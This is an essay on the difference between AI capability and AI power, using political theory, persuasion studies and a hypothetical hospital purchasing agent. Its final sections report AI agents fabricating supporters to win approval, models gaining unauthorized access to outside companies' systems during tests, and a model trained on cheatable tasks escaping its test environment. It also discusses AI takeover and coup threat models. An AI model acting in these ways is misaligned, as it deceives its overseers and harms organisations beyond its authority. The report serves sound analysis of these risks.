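# The difference between AI capability and AI power

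## The claim that a capable AI need not be powerful

Some writers on AI policy argue that a capable AI system need not be powerful. A system's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Its power is its ability to bring about consequential changes in the world, including by getting others to act. These writers hold that a system has only as much power as people give it, so even a very capable system would control nothing if people gave it none. They therefore reject an inference common in forecasts, that if AI systems outperform human experts at most work, they will also run companies, ministries or armies.

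A good deal of policy depends on who is right. If capability brings power, safety depends mostly on the companies that build AI systems and on how fast they build. If power has to be granted separately, safety also depends on hospitals, banks and regulators, because they decide how much control to give those systems.

### The argument in steps

To delegate is to hand a task or decision to another party, with the means to carry it out. The person or organisation that delegates is the principal. Economists call the receiving party the agent, which invites confusion, because an AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code or sending messages. "The delegate" is a safer name for the economists' agent. In these terms the argument runs as follows:

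1. Power over anything consequential requires means (money, equipment, access, legal standing) and the compliance of other people.
2. An AI system gets means and compliance only through delegation.
3. People can limit what they delegate.
4. Therefore a highly capable AI system need not control anything consequential.

The numbered argument combines two published versions. Most of premise 1 comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and most of premises 2 and 3 come from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

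The conclusion that a capable AI need not be powerful is compatible with an AI system that controls a great deal, provided people chose to delegate a great deal to it. Reassurance would require the stronger conclusion that a capable AI will not be powerful, and for that, premise 3 would have to be that people *will* limit what they delegate. This is a claim about how hospitals, firms and governments behave under pressure, which no definition of power can establish.

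The definitions explain why an AI can have capability without power. The definition of capability includes the condition "with the means to do it", which the definition of power lacks. For example, a surgeon without an operating theatre still has all her skill but cannot operate on anyone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor published their version of this claim in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They object to focusing on intelligence because nobody can define it well across species or measure it on a single scale. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into capability and power. They consider power the one that matters for AI's effects and define it as "the ability to modify one's environment".

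Even a thermostat modifies its environment, so that definition is very broad. It also doesn't mention the most common way powerful people change things, which is by getting others to do it. The definition at the start of this section therefore adds that the changes must be consequential and that they may come about through other people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which compares intelligence to size. Size also has many dimensions, and some comparisons are unclear, such as whether a long, thin snake is larger than a man, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about measurement, but it does not address the distinction between capability and power. Even if a future system were far more intelligent than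 any person, what it controls would be a separate question.

A diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay traces a chain from rising capability, through power, to loss of control, to show where they think the disagreement lies. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, people who expect superintelligence treat the first link as more or less automatic and focus on the second, trying to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor do not take the first link for granted, and they look for safety in the institutions, incentives and rules that determine who uses AI systems and under what constraints. The second link also needs an argument. Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most work on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems might seize vast power, but few authors go on to show that humans would lose theirs as a result.

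In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", and so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. For example, a bank's cap on payments does not change when a customer uses a better model.

That phrase combines a description of the world ("are") with a recommendation (the parenthetical "should be"). The difference matters because a payment cap constrains a system only if someone has introduced it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the mixture, calling their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Their restatement therefore supports premise 3 as a claim about what people can do, but it gives much less support to the idea that they will do it.

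### Patel: authority and trust

Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He recounts defining intelligence, in a conversation, as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the point and added that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone believes this, so the definition must describe power instead. The alternative is to define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people do not have the most of that skill, and Patel remarks that physicists are not running the world.

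Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel also contrasts individuals with groups, noting that Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

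The Stalin example shows that we can't define intelligence as success and then use it to explain success, but it leaves open how much intelligence in the narrower sense contributes to power. One of Patel's readers replied that power may also select for charisma and a taste for risk while intelligence remains a strong input, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The record of heads of state also covers only differences between humans, so it may be a poor guide to a much larger gap in intelligence.

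Another reader, commenting on a repost of the essay, argued that thousands of near-identical copies of one model could work together, so the system would bring its own collaborators. Patel's account of power could be right about presidents but wrong about such a system, because Patel assumes that collaborators are people who can withhold their trust.

Patel's claim about AI is narrower than the title of his essay suggests. He allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he denies that the present way of making models smarter, by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, has a strong connection with power. He still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, which amounts to predicting that people will delegate a lot to AI. His essay therefore supports premise 1 but offers no reassurance about premise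 3.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The claim that power rests on authority and trust does not depend on when capability arrives, but the new forecast does weaken one support for his May argument. In May he could point out that models were improving at coding and similar tasks, which have little to do with gaining power. "Every field" presumably includes negotiation, management and political campaigning, which have a lot to do with it. For now, capabilities are still uneven. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from later in November, notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but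 cannot do the work of Patel's video editor.

In a footnote to their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. Fourteen months later, Patel cited the evaluator METR, whose staff had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR found that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and judged that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of how far away recursive self-improvement was look wrong. But their argument that better technical design cannot overcome limits outside that design still stands. Faster research would refute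 their thesis only if the improved systems also overcame those limits.

### The opposing view, and where each objection lands

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith take the link from capability to power much more seriously. They argue that money, computing power, allies and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal and plans well has a reason to acquire them. Capability alone is not enough on this view either, and Carlsmith specifies three sets of conditions that must hold before the danger arises. When they do hold, a more capable system is more likely to succeed.

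Capability is what a system can do once it has the means, and getting the means is itself a task. A system that is good at nearly every task would be good at that one too, and could perhaps start from very little. The condition "once it has the means" would then barely distinguish capability from power.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also argues that humans could still have very little chance of controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

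Objections to the argument strike at different places, and an answer to one is seldom an answer to the others.

According to Premise 1, power requires human compliance. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on how AI might centralise control, disputes that this will remain true. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders or stall, but AI agents might replace both. Whoever commands the agents would benefit first, so the objection is partly about human power, but replacing the soldiers and officials would still remove the check on which the premise relies.

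Bostrom, Carlsmith and Christiano dispute premise 2, as they think a system might gain power that nobody granted. A milder objection is that the tools that come with a task often allow more than the task requires, in which case the principal has handed over power without deciding to.

Premise 3 draws the most objections. Checking a system's work costs money, and people come to follow its advice without thinking about it. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, however careful the others are, and that auditing and monitoring will fail against systems far more capable than humans. A principal may also be unable to take back what it delegated, because nobody on its staff remembers how to do the work.

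The main objection is consistent with all three premises. Capable systems are useful, so people delegate to them, and those who hold back lose ground to those who do not. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes an argument of this type, in which humans lose their influence because machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role, even though no system seeks power. People could limit delegation throughout this process, but they do not.

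### The purchasing agent

A hypothetical example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, helps distinguish capability from power. A hospital uses an AI purchasing agent to handle 10,000 supply orders a month. The agent reads stock records, places orders through the hospital's purchasing account and emails suppliers. Having a member of staff review an order before it goes out costs the hospital 5 dollars. An uncaught error, such as a duplicate shipment or the wrong size of surgical glove, costs 1,000 dollars on average.

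| Term | Meaning | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it | Forecast demand, compare prices, negotiate a supply contract if someone asked |
| Permission | What the surrounding software will not stop a system from doing | Order any item from any supplier in the purchasing system; email any address |
| Authorization | What the principal has actually asked or allowed the system to do, usually narrower than its permissions | Reorder items on an approved list from approved suppliers |
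| Power | The ability to bring about consequential changes in the world, including by getting others to act | Settle what is on the shelves of the wards, as long as suppliers ship and the finance office pays |

Each row can change without the others changing. If the hospital installs a better model, the agent becomes more capable but its permissions stay the same. If the hospital closes the purchasing account, the agent is as capable as before but can no longer buy supplies. Systems with power but little capability are easier to overlook. A short script that reorders an item whenever stock falls below a minimum has almost no capability, but with the same account it would have much of the agent's power, which test scores would not show.

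Suppose the hospital now lets the agent only recommend orders, and a purchasing manager decides whether to approve each one. The manager has formal authority, the right to decide, but may not have real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. A manager who approves all 10,000 recommendations at a glance has passed real authority to the agent, even though no permissions changed. Following a system's recommendation without independently judging it is called deference.

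The review threshold is the error rate below which checking the agent's work costs the hospital more than it saves. If reviewers catch every error, the threshold is 5 divided by 1,000, or 0.5 percent, which is 50 bad orders a month. If the agent's error rate falls below the threshold, the hospital has a financial reason to stop checking, so a gain in capability can lead to a gain in power. Withdrawal means taking back delegated authority and doing the work another way. The hospital can withdraw in practice only while it still has staff who know how to order supplies.

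Whoever has to judge such a system, whether a hospital manager or a regulator, needs to answer these questions, in this order:

1. Whose cooperation does the system need in order to change anything that matters, and could those people refuse?
2. Could it gain power that nobody granted?
3. What has the principal authorized it to do, and where do the limits lie?
4. What do its tools let it do beyond the task?
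5. At what error rate does human review stop being worth its cost?
6. How often do people follow its advice without judging it for themselves?
7. What do the least careful users allow it to do, and do others have to follow them?
8. Could the principal take the authority back, and how would the work get done afterwards?
9. What happened when people in other fields delegated comparable decisions to machines?

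## Whose cooperation the system needs

The argument's first premise, that power over anything important depends on other people's compliance, is much older than AI. Political writers have held since the sixteenth century that rulers have only the power their subjects lend them, and Patel's explanation of presidential power is a recent version of that view. But the view also gives a reason to worry, because if the main limit on rulers is their need for human helpers, AI could weaken that limit by doing the helpers' work.

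### Power on loan

La Boétie wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in France around 1548, when he was about eighteen, and Harry Kurz translated it in 1942. In it, La Boétie asks how one man, often weak and cowardly, can mistreat a million others. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so the eyes that spy on people and the hands that beat them must belong to the people themselves. La Boétie concludes that if the tyrant's subjects stop supporting him, he will fall without a fight, like a statue that has lost its pedestal.

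People rarely do this, and La Boétie gives two reasons. One is habit, since the first generation submits to force and those born later take submission for granted. The other, which he considers the secret of domination, is a chain of self-interest. Five or six men have influence over the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, governing provinces or handling money. In the end, tyranny looks profitable to almost as many people as would like to be free. So a ruler depends on some people far more than on others.

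Hume observes in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that the governed always have force on their side, so their governors can rely only on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might force his ordinary subjects to act against their will, but he had to lead the mamluks, the soldiers he used to force them, through their opinions. Hume treats fear as secondary because one man's physical strength is limited, so people fear a tyrant only because they expect others to obey him.

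Opinion in this sense is weaker than consent, because people can believe that a government is useful, or has a right to rule, without having agreed to it. In another essay, *Of the Original Contract*, Hume criticises philosophers who claim that even long-established governments rest on consent alone.

Hannah Arendt distinguished power from violence. In her account, power belongs to groups. It appears when people act together and "vanishes the moment they disperse", a line from *The Human Condition* quoted by Markell (2011) in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*. Violence relies on tools and can, up to a point, work without many people. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) points out that governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian revolution, weapons changed hands within hours. During the student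 protests in France, de Gaulle had to leave Paris to seek his generals' support and make concessions to get it, which Arendt takes as a sign that he could not simply command them.

Arendt uses "power" more narrowly than most people do. In her terms, a gunman who robs a bank has the means of violence but not power, even though he brings about a consequential change. Her claim that violence can never create power therefore doesn't rule out control by a violent few. She says Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre and submission if he had used them against Stalin or Hitler.

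Gene Sharp, who spent his career studying nonviolent resistance, turned these ideas into a theory that protesters could use. Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, an abridgement of his 1973 book, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

1. authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
2. the number of people who obey and help
3. the skills and knowledge of those people
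4. habits, beliefs and a common faith or mission
5. material resources
6. sanctions, meaning punishments for disobedience

Sharp argues that all six sources of power depend on obedience, and that people obey for a mixture of reasons: habit, fear of sanctions, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference and a lack of self-confidence. Punishment achieves less than it seems to. If police have to drag a man to jail because he refuses to walk, they have not made him obey. Force can move people, hold them or take their property, but most of what rulers want is work, and they cannot get a ditch dug by shooting the men who refuse to dig it.

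### Why refusal is harder than it sounds

Gene Sharp counts soldiers, police and officials among the people whose consent a ruler needs. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, says Koen Koch misread Sharp on this point when he argued that modern states have so many sources of power that losing popular support would hardly affect them. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, accepts that loyal police can punish everyone else, but points out that something other than punishment must hold the ruling group together.

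This reply works, but it makes the theory much less comforting. La Boétie began with a million subjects, and the refusals that matter may now be those of a few thousand armed men and officials. Sharp also counts obedience out of fear as a form of consent, and by that definition it is hard to see how any government could lack consent. We can still make the more modest claim that every ruler so far has needed some people who were able to refuse.

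Martin also objects that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, whereas in a typical bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, and routine keeps all of them cooperating. His best example is a factory. The employees could in principle walk out and start producing somewhere else, but the new site would belong to someone, the police would evict them, and their old employer would have little trouble hiring replacements. Workers also disagree among themselves, and many benefit from the system they might bring down. So a refusal matters only to the extent that the person refusing is hard to replace, a condition that Sharp's theory doesn't emphasize.

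Martin still prefers Sharp's theory for activists, because they can use it to decide what to do and because experienced organisers usually know the local institutions well enough to fill in what it omits. That is a fair defence of the theory as a guide to protest, but the omission is serious for someone judging how much power a system holds.

Even people who are hard to replace have a collective action problem, because each may want a general refusal but not want to go first. Suppose a ruler has 6,000 officials and can punish 60 of them a month. If only 60 refuse their orders, the ruler can punish them all, but if all 6,000 refuse, each runs a risk of only 1 in 100. A general refusal would therefore be fairly safe, but it has to start with a small group that nobody wants to be in. Sharp writes that subjects without independent organisations "can be dealt with one by one". His remedy is many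 such organisations, including churches, unions, professional bodies and towns, through which people can refuse together.

Martin doubts that these bodies reliably support refusal. Unions arose from workers' struggles, yet many later opposed strikes started by their own members. He also cites the Iranian revolution of 1978 and 1979, in which mass refusal, organised largely through the bazaars, brought down the Shah. Centralised repression soon returned, partly because the Shah's bureaucracy and armed forces remained for the new rulers to use.

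### What the theory implies about AI

The theory mostly supports the claim that capability is not enough for an AI system to gain power for itself. Capability directly supplies only one of Sharp's six sources of power, skills and knowledge. Other people own and maintain the system's chips, buildings and electricity supply. The system has no police, and people can decide, at least at first, whether to accept its right to give instructions. A very capable system might gain some of the other sources through persuasion, but people could still refuse to cooperate.

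The theory predicts a much worse outcome when the power-seeker is a person who has AI. Arendt recognized this danger in 1969. She wrote that no government has ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The remark reappears in her book *On Violence*, and Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes the passage in an article from the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College.

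Elsewhere in her essay, Arendt repeats a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". That was wrong by at least half a century, which is a reason for caution about dates, but her reasoning does not depend on the date. If anything, she drew the exception too narrowly, because robot soldiers replace only the people who punish. Sharp could answer that punishing people who refuse to dig a ditch does not get it dug. But a ruler with automatic excavators does not need the diggers, so replacing clerks and labourers removes Sharp's best argument, just as replacing soldiers removes Arendt's.

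La Boétie's chain gives a rough idea of how many people a ruler needs. His tyrant has 6 close associates, 600 people below them and 6,000 below those, or 6,606 in all. If AI did the work of the lowest rank, the ruler would need 606 people, and if it did the work of the lowest two, he would need 6. The true number would be higher, because machines need technicians and spare parts, and the technicians could refuse too. A small group may also find it easier to agree to refuse than a large one, but a ruler can watch and pay a small group more easily. AI surveillance would also change the earlier arithmetic. If the ruler could punish 6,000 officials a month instead of 60, refusing in large numbers would no longer protect them.

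### Losing influence without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies, even without a tyrant. It offers two explanations for why economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, so they have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second explanation because we have never seen a society in which it did not hold. If AI takes over the work, that explanation no longer holds, and people's deliberate influence weakens as well.

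The economic argument is that firms produce what people want because people spend their wages on it. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other work, but AI may be able to do that work too. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose to firms that do not. Investors would favour AI labour because they can copy it, and people would stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would make replacing human workers even more necessary.

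Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 6. Workers together earn the same as before, but their wages have only a tenth of their former influence on what the economy produces. People might hardly notice this relative loss. The loss becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people cannot afford necessities even in a booming economy.

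Culture, in the paper's broad sense, includes beliefs, practices and art. Until now it has spread from person to person, and practices that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm. If AI systems write, select and pass on most cultural material, a harmful idea could thrive without people to spread it, and could improve faster than people learn to resist it. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. One persona that did little harm is weak evidence about the future of culture, but it does show that a pattern can pass from model to model partly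 because models reproduce it easily.

States need their citizens for taxes, soldiers and the daily running of government. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more inclusive, and they point to states that live on oil revenue as examples of what happens when the need is weaker. They expect AI to weaken this need. Tax revenue would come from AI profits. Automated police would not mutiny, and could break up a protest before it grew. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI. Governments would adopt all this partly for fear of falling behind rival states, and elections could continue throughout. Arendt called bureaucracy the rule of Nobody and thought it the most tyrannical kind of government, because no one is left to answer for what happens.

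Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the state to protect them from the economy, or on culture to restrain the state, because influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it solves the economic problem but makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

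The argument may overstate how much political influence depends on work. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies take great care not to offend them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that states may need their citizens' labour more while building democratic institutions than while keeping them. But pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still run on human labour, and nobody knows how long democratic institutions would last without it.

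The century of stable labour shares covers the tractor, the assembly line and the computer, so a sceptic can also take it as a sign that economies adapt. Kulveit and colleagues have to argue that AI is different in kind because it could do both the old jobs and the new ones. They may be right, but the historical figures cannot show it. Their paper describes incentives and does not estimate how fast people are losing influence. It does propose ways to measure this, such as tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make.

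Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger and ask for help avoiding it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system could do exactly what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want. A firm that asks its AI how to preserve human influence still has to compete with a firm that asks how to cut costs. This answer is convincing wherever restraint puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Governments can remove that disadvantage, as they did with child labour, so the outcome depends on whether they act while they still need their citizens. The paper shows how people could fail to limit what they delegate, but not that this is inevitable.

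### When the power goes to whoever commands the AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, describes a faster route. It gives three ways in which AI could let plotters do without the many helpers that a coup has always needed. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to him. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

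In all three cases the AI systems do as their commander wishes, and the commander ends up with the power. A capable AI need not be powerful itself, but it can make its owner very powerful, and its obedience is part of the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists this risk, which it calls human takeover, separately from takeover by AI. To reduce it, the paper recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against AI assistance with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. Most of these measures add people whose refusal would matter. An AI soldier that refused unlawful orders would also restore a lost check, but its refusals would be a kind of power, and someone would have to decide which orders it may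 refuse.

### Listing the people who could stop it

The theory and the objections to it suggest a procedure for judging a particular system:

1. List everyone who has to act for the system's decisions to take effect, including those who run the system itself.
2. Note how much each person could stop alone, and how much only with others.
3. Strike out anyone whom AI could replace before the refusal did much harm.
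4. For each person struck out, add whoever controls the replacement.
5. Ask whether those who remain would notice a reason to refuse, and whether they could afford to.

For the purchasing agent, suppose that the hospital divides its 10,000 monthly orders equally among 40 approved suppliers, so that each receives 250.

| Who has to cooperate | What a refusal would stop | Could AI replace them? | Still on the list? |
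|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who control the purchasing account | Every order | No, the legal right to spend the money is theirs | Yes |
| Staff who administer the agent's access | Every order | In part | Yes, at least one of them |
| The company that supplies the model | Every order, until the hospital finds another company | No, but a competitor could | Yes |
| Finance clerks who pay the invoices | Every order, once unpaid suppliers lose patience | Yes | No |
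| The order desk at one supplier | 250 orders, which the agent could place elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Warehouse workers and drivers | Little alone, every order together | Only with robots and driverless vehicles | Yes, as a group |
| Ward staff who unpack the supplies | Little alone, most deliveries together | Only with robots | Yes, as a group |

The agent has little power of its own because several people could stop it immediately, but fewer of them would see a reason to. Managers can stop everything but see only monthly totals, and drivers see only boxes. The finance clerks are the most likely to notice a strange invoice, but they are also the easiest to replace with software. If the hospital replaces them, step 4 adds the finance director and the supplier of the payment software to the list. If that supplier also provided the purchasing agent, one company would both place the orders and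 approve the payments.

Someone can also stay on the list of people whose cooperation the system needs even when refusing would now do too much harm to be practical. The managers would be in this position if closing the purchasing account left the wards without gloves.

The agent cannot by itself remove anyone from the list of people whose cooperation it needs. The hospital does that when it buys software to do a clerk's job, and the finance director who signs the contract probably sees it as a cheaper way to process invoices.

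## Whether it could gain power nobody granted

People often gain power that nobody gave them, by persuading others, making money or breaking in. This casts doubt on the claim in premise 2 that an AI system gets means and compliance only through delegation. If an AI system could gain power in the same ways, a hospital could be careful about everything it delegated and still lose control.

### Persuading people

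Persuasion is consistent with the premise that power comes "only through delegation". If the purchasing agent persuades a manager to raise its spending limit, the manager has granted the extra power. But persuasion is a problem for premise 3, because people can limit what they delegate only if they can resist a system that argues for more.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor were fairly confident that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A fair test would need skilled human persuaders and a real action that leaves the person who takes it worse off. That is hard to arrange because researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

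*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on skilled persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The skilled persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

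| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

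The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not significantly improve. AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

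In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. The experiment measured a real action, but few people would say that giving pennies to a children's charity is against their interests.

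*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that part of the prediction. In the first study, which had 1,242 participants, some took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Under deceptive persuasion, this fell to 62 percent with a human and 55 percent with Claude, so following Claude's advice cost them money. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success, but they were ordinary online workers.

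Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about money, health and policy. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in three countries, it changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the studies compared it with slanted information cards, not human persuaders. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. In *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) compared AI and human authors of messages that urged people to do sensible or foolish things. The AI authors did better on every measure, but the work is a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size.

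None of these experiments refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because none combined trained persuaders with listeners who had something real to lose. But AI has beaten trained persuaders when the listener had little to lose, and untrained persuaders when the listener had money to lose. It would be surprising if AI lost to trained persuaders when the stakes were real, particularly since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model.

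Winning an argument is still far from gaining power. A persuasive system needs someone to give it a channel, and it needs an audience willing to keep reading. Its effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared within five months. Quiz takers who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer became less willing to follow it afterwards, which did not happen with human persuaders.

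Heninger and Johnson suggest a more fundamental limit in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. Parts of human behaviour may be chaotic, meaning that tiny unknown differences grow until prediction fails. This would make precise long-term control of a person hard for any system. However, a persuader that stays in contact can keep adjusting its approach, so the limit mostly protects people who can end the conversation.

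A system that needs one signature on a contract only has to persuade the signer briefly, because the contract stays in force even if they later change their mind. Suppose any one of 20 managers can approve a request, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to it when they should not. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If two named managers must both agree, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. These figures assume that managers decide independently. If the same arguments convince all of them, the two figures move closer together. Even so, the hospital's approval rules would matter far more than a small difference in the system's persuasive skill.

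*Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) describes an AI agent's attempt to gain power nobody had granted it. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the agent needed a volunteer's approval for a change to some public software. It invented people who supported the change, but someone noticed.

### Earning money

Bostrom and Carlsmith count money among the things a goal-directed system has reason to acquire. Earning it takes ordinary commercial skill, such as finding something people will pay for, pricing it sensibly and not getting cheated.

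In an early trial called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Models have improved so much since then that the loss is poor evidence of what a model could earn today.

Anthropic supplied the shop's premises and starting money, and people from a partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves. A more profitable model would have needed the same help. Profits legally belong to whoever owns the business, and banks can freeze accounts. A system might hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but it would still need sellers who accept it and deliver the goods.

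The main risk is that the owner stops paying attention. Suppose an investor gives a trading agent 10,000 dollars and lets it reinvest what it makes. At 5 percent a month, which would be an extraordinary return, it would control about 187,000 dollars after five years. The investor authorized every step but never decided to trust the agent with that much. Money can therefore increase a system's power well beyond the original grant without anyone breaking a rule, probably most often when the system is doing well.

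### Access that nobody gave

Unauthorized access is the hardest case for the premise, because the system's owner has delegated nothing to the agent that enters it. Mollick recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

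One reading is that the agents took power nobody had granted. Neither Hugging Face nor the three organisations had agreed to anything, and both AI companies had meant to keep the agents away from outside systems. The other reading is that the AI companies granted the agents too much power. They had removed safeguards to measure hacking ability and given the agents hacking tasks.

The second reading fits much of the Anthropic case. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the models "broke out" of a test environment, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. The company had relied largely on one layer of protection. It had also told the models that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

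But a mistaken grant does not explain what the models did with it. If the hospital accidentally leaves its payroll system open to the purchasing agent, it has not asked the agent to change anyone's salary. Anthropic accepts that the models were partly to blame, because they may have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

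The company also ran an experiment that separates this willingness from capability. It trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to escape its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved far less badly, so skill at hacking was not enough to produce the behaviour.

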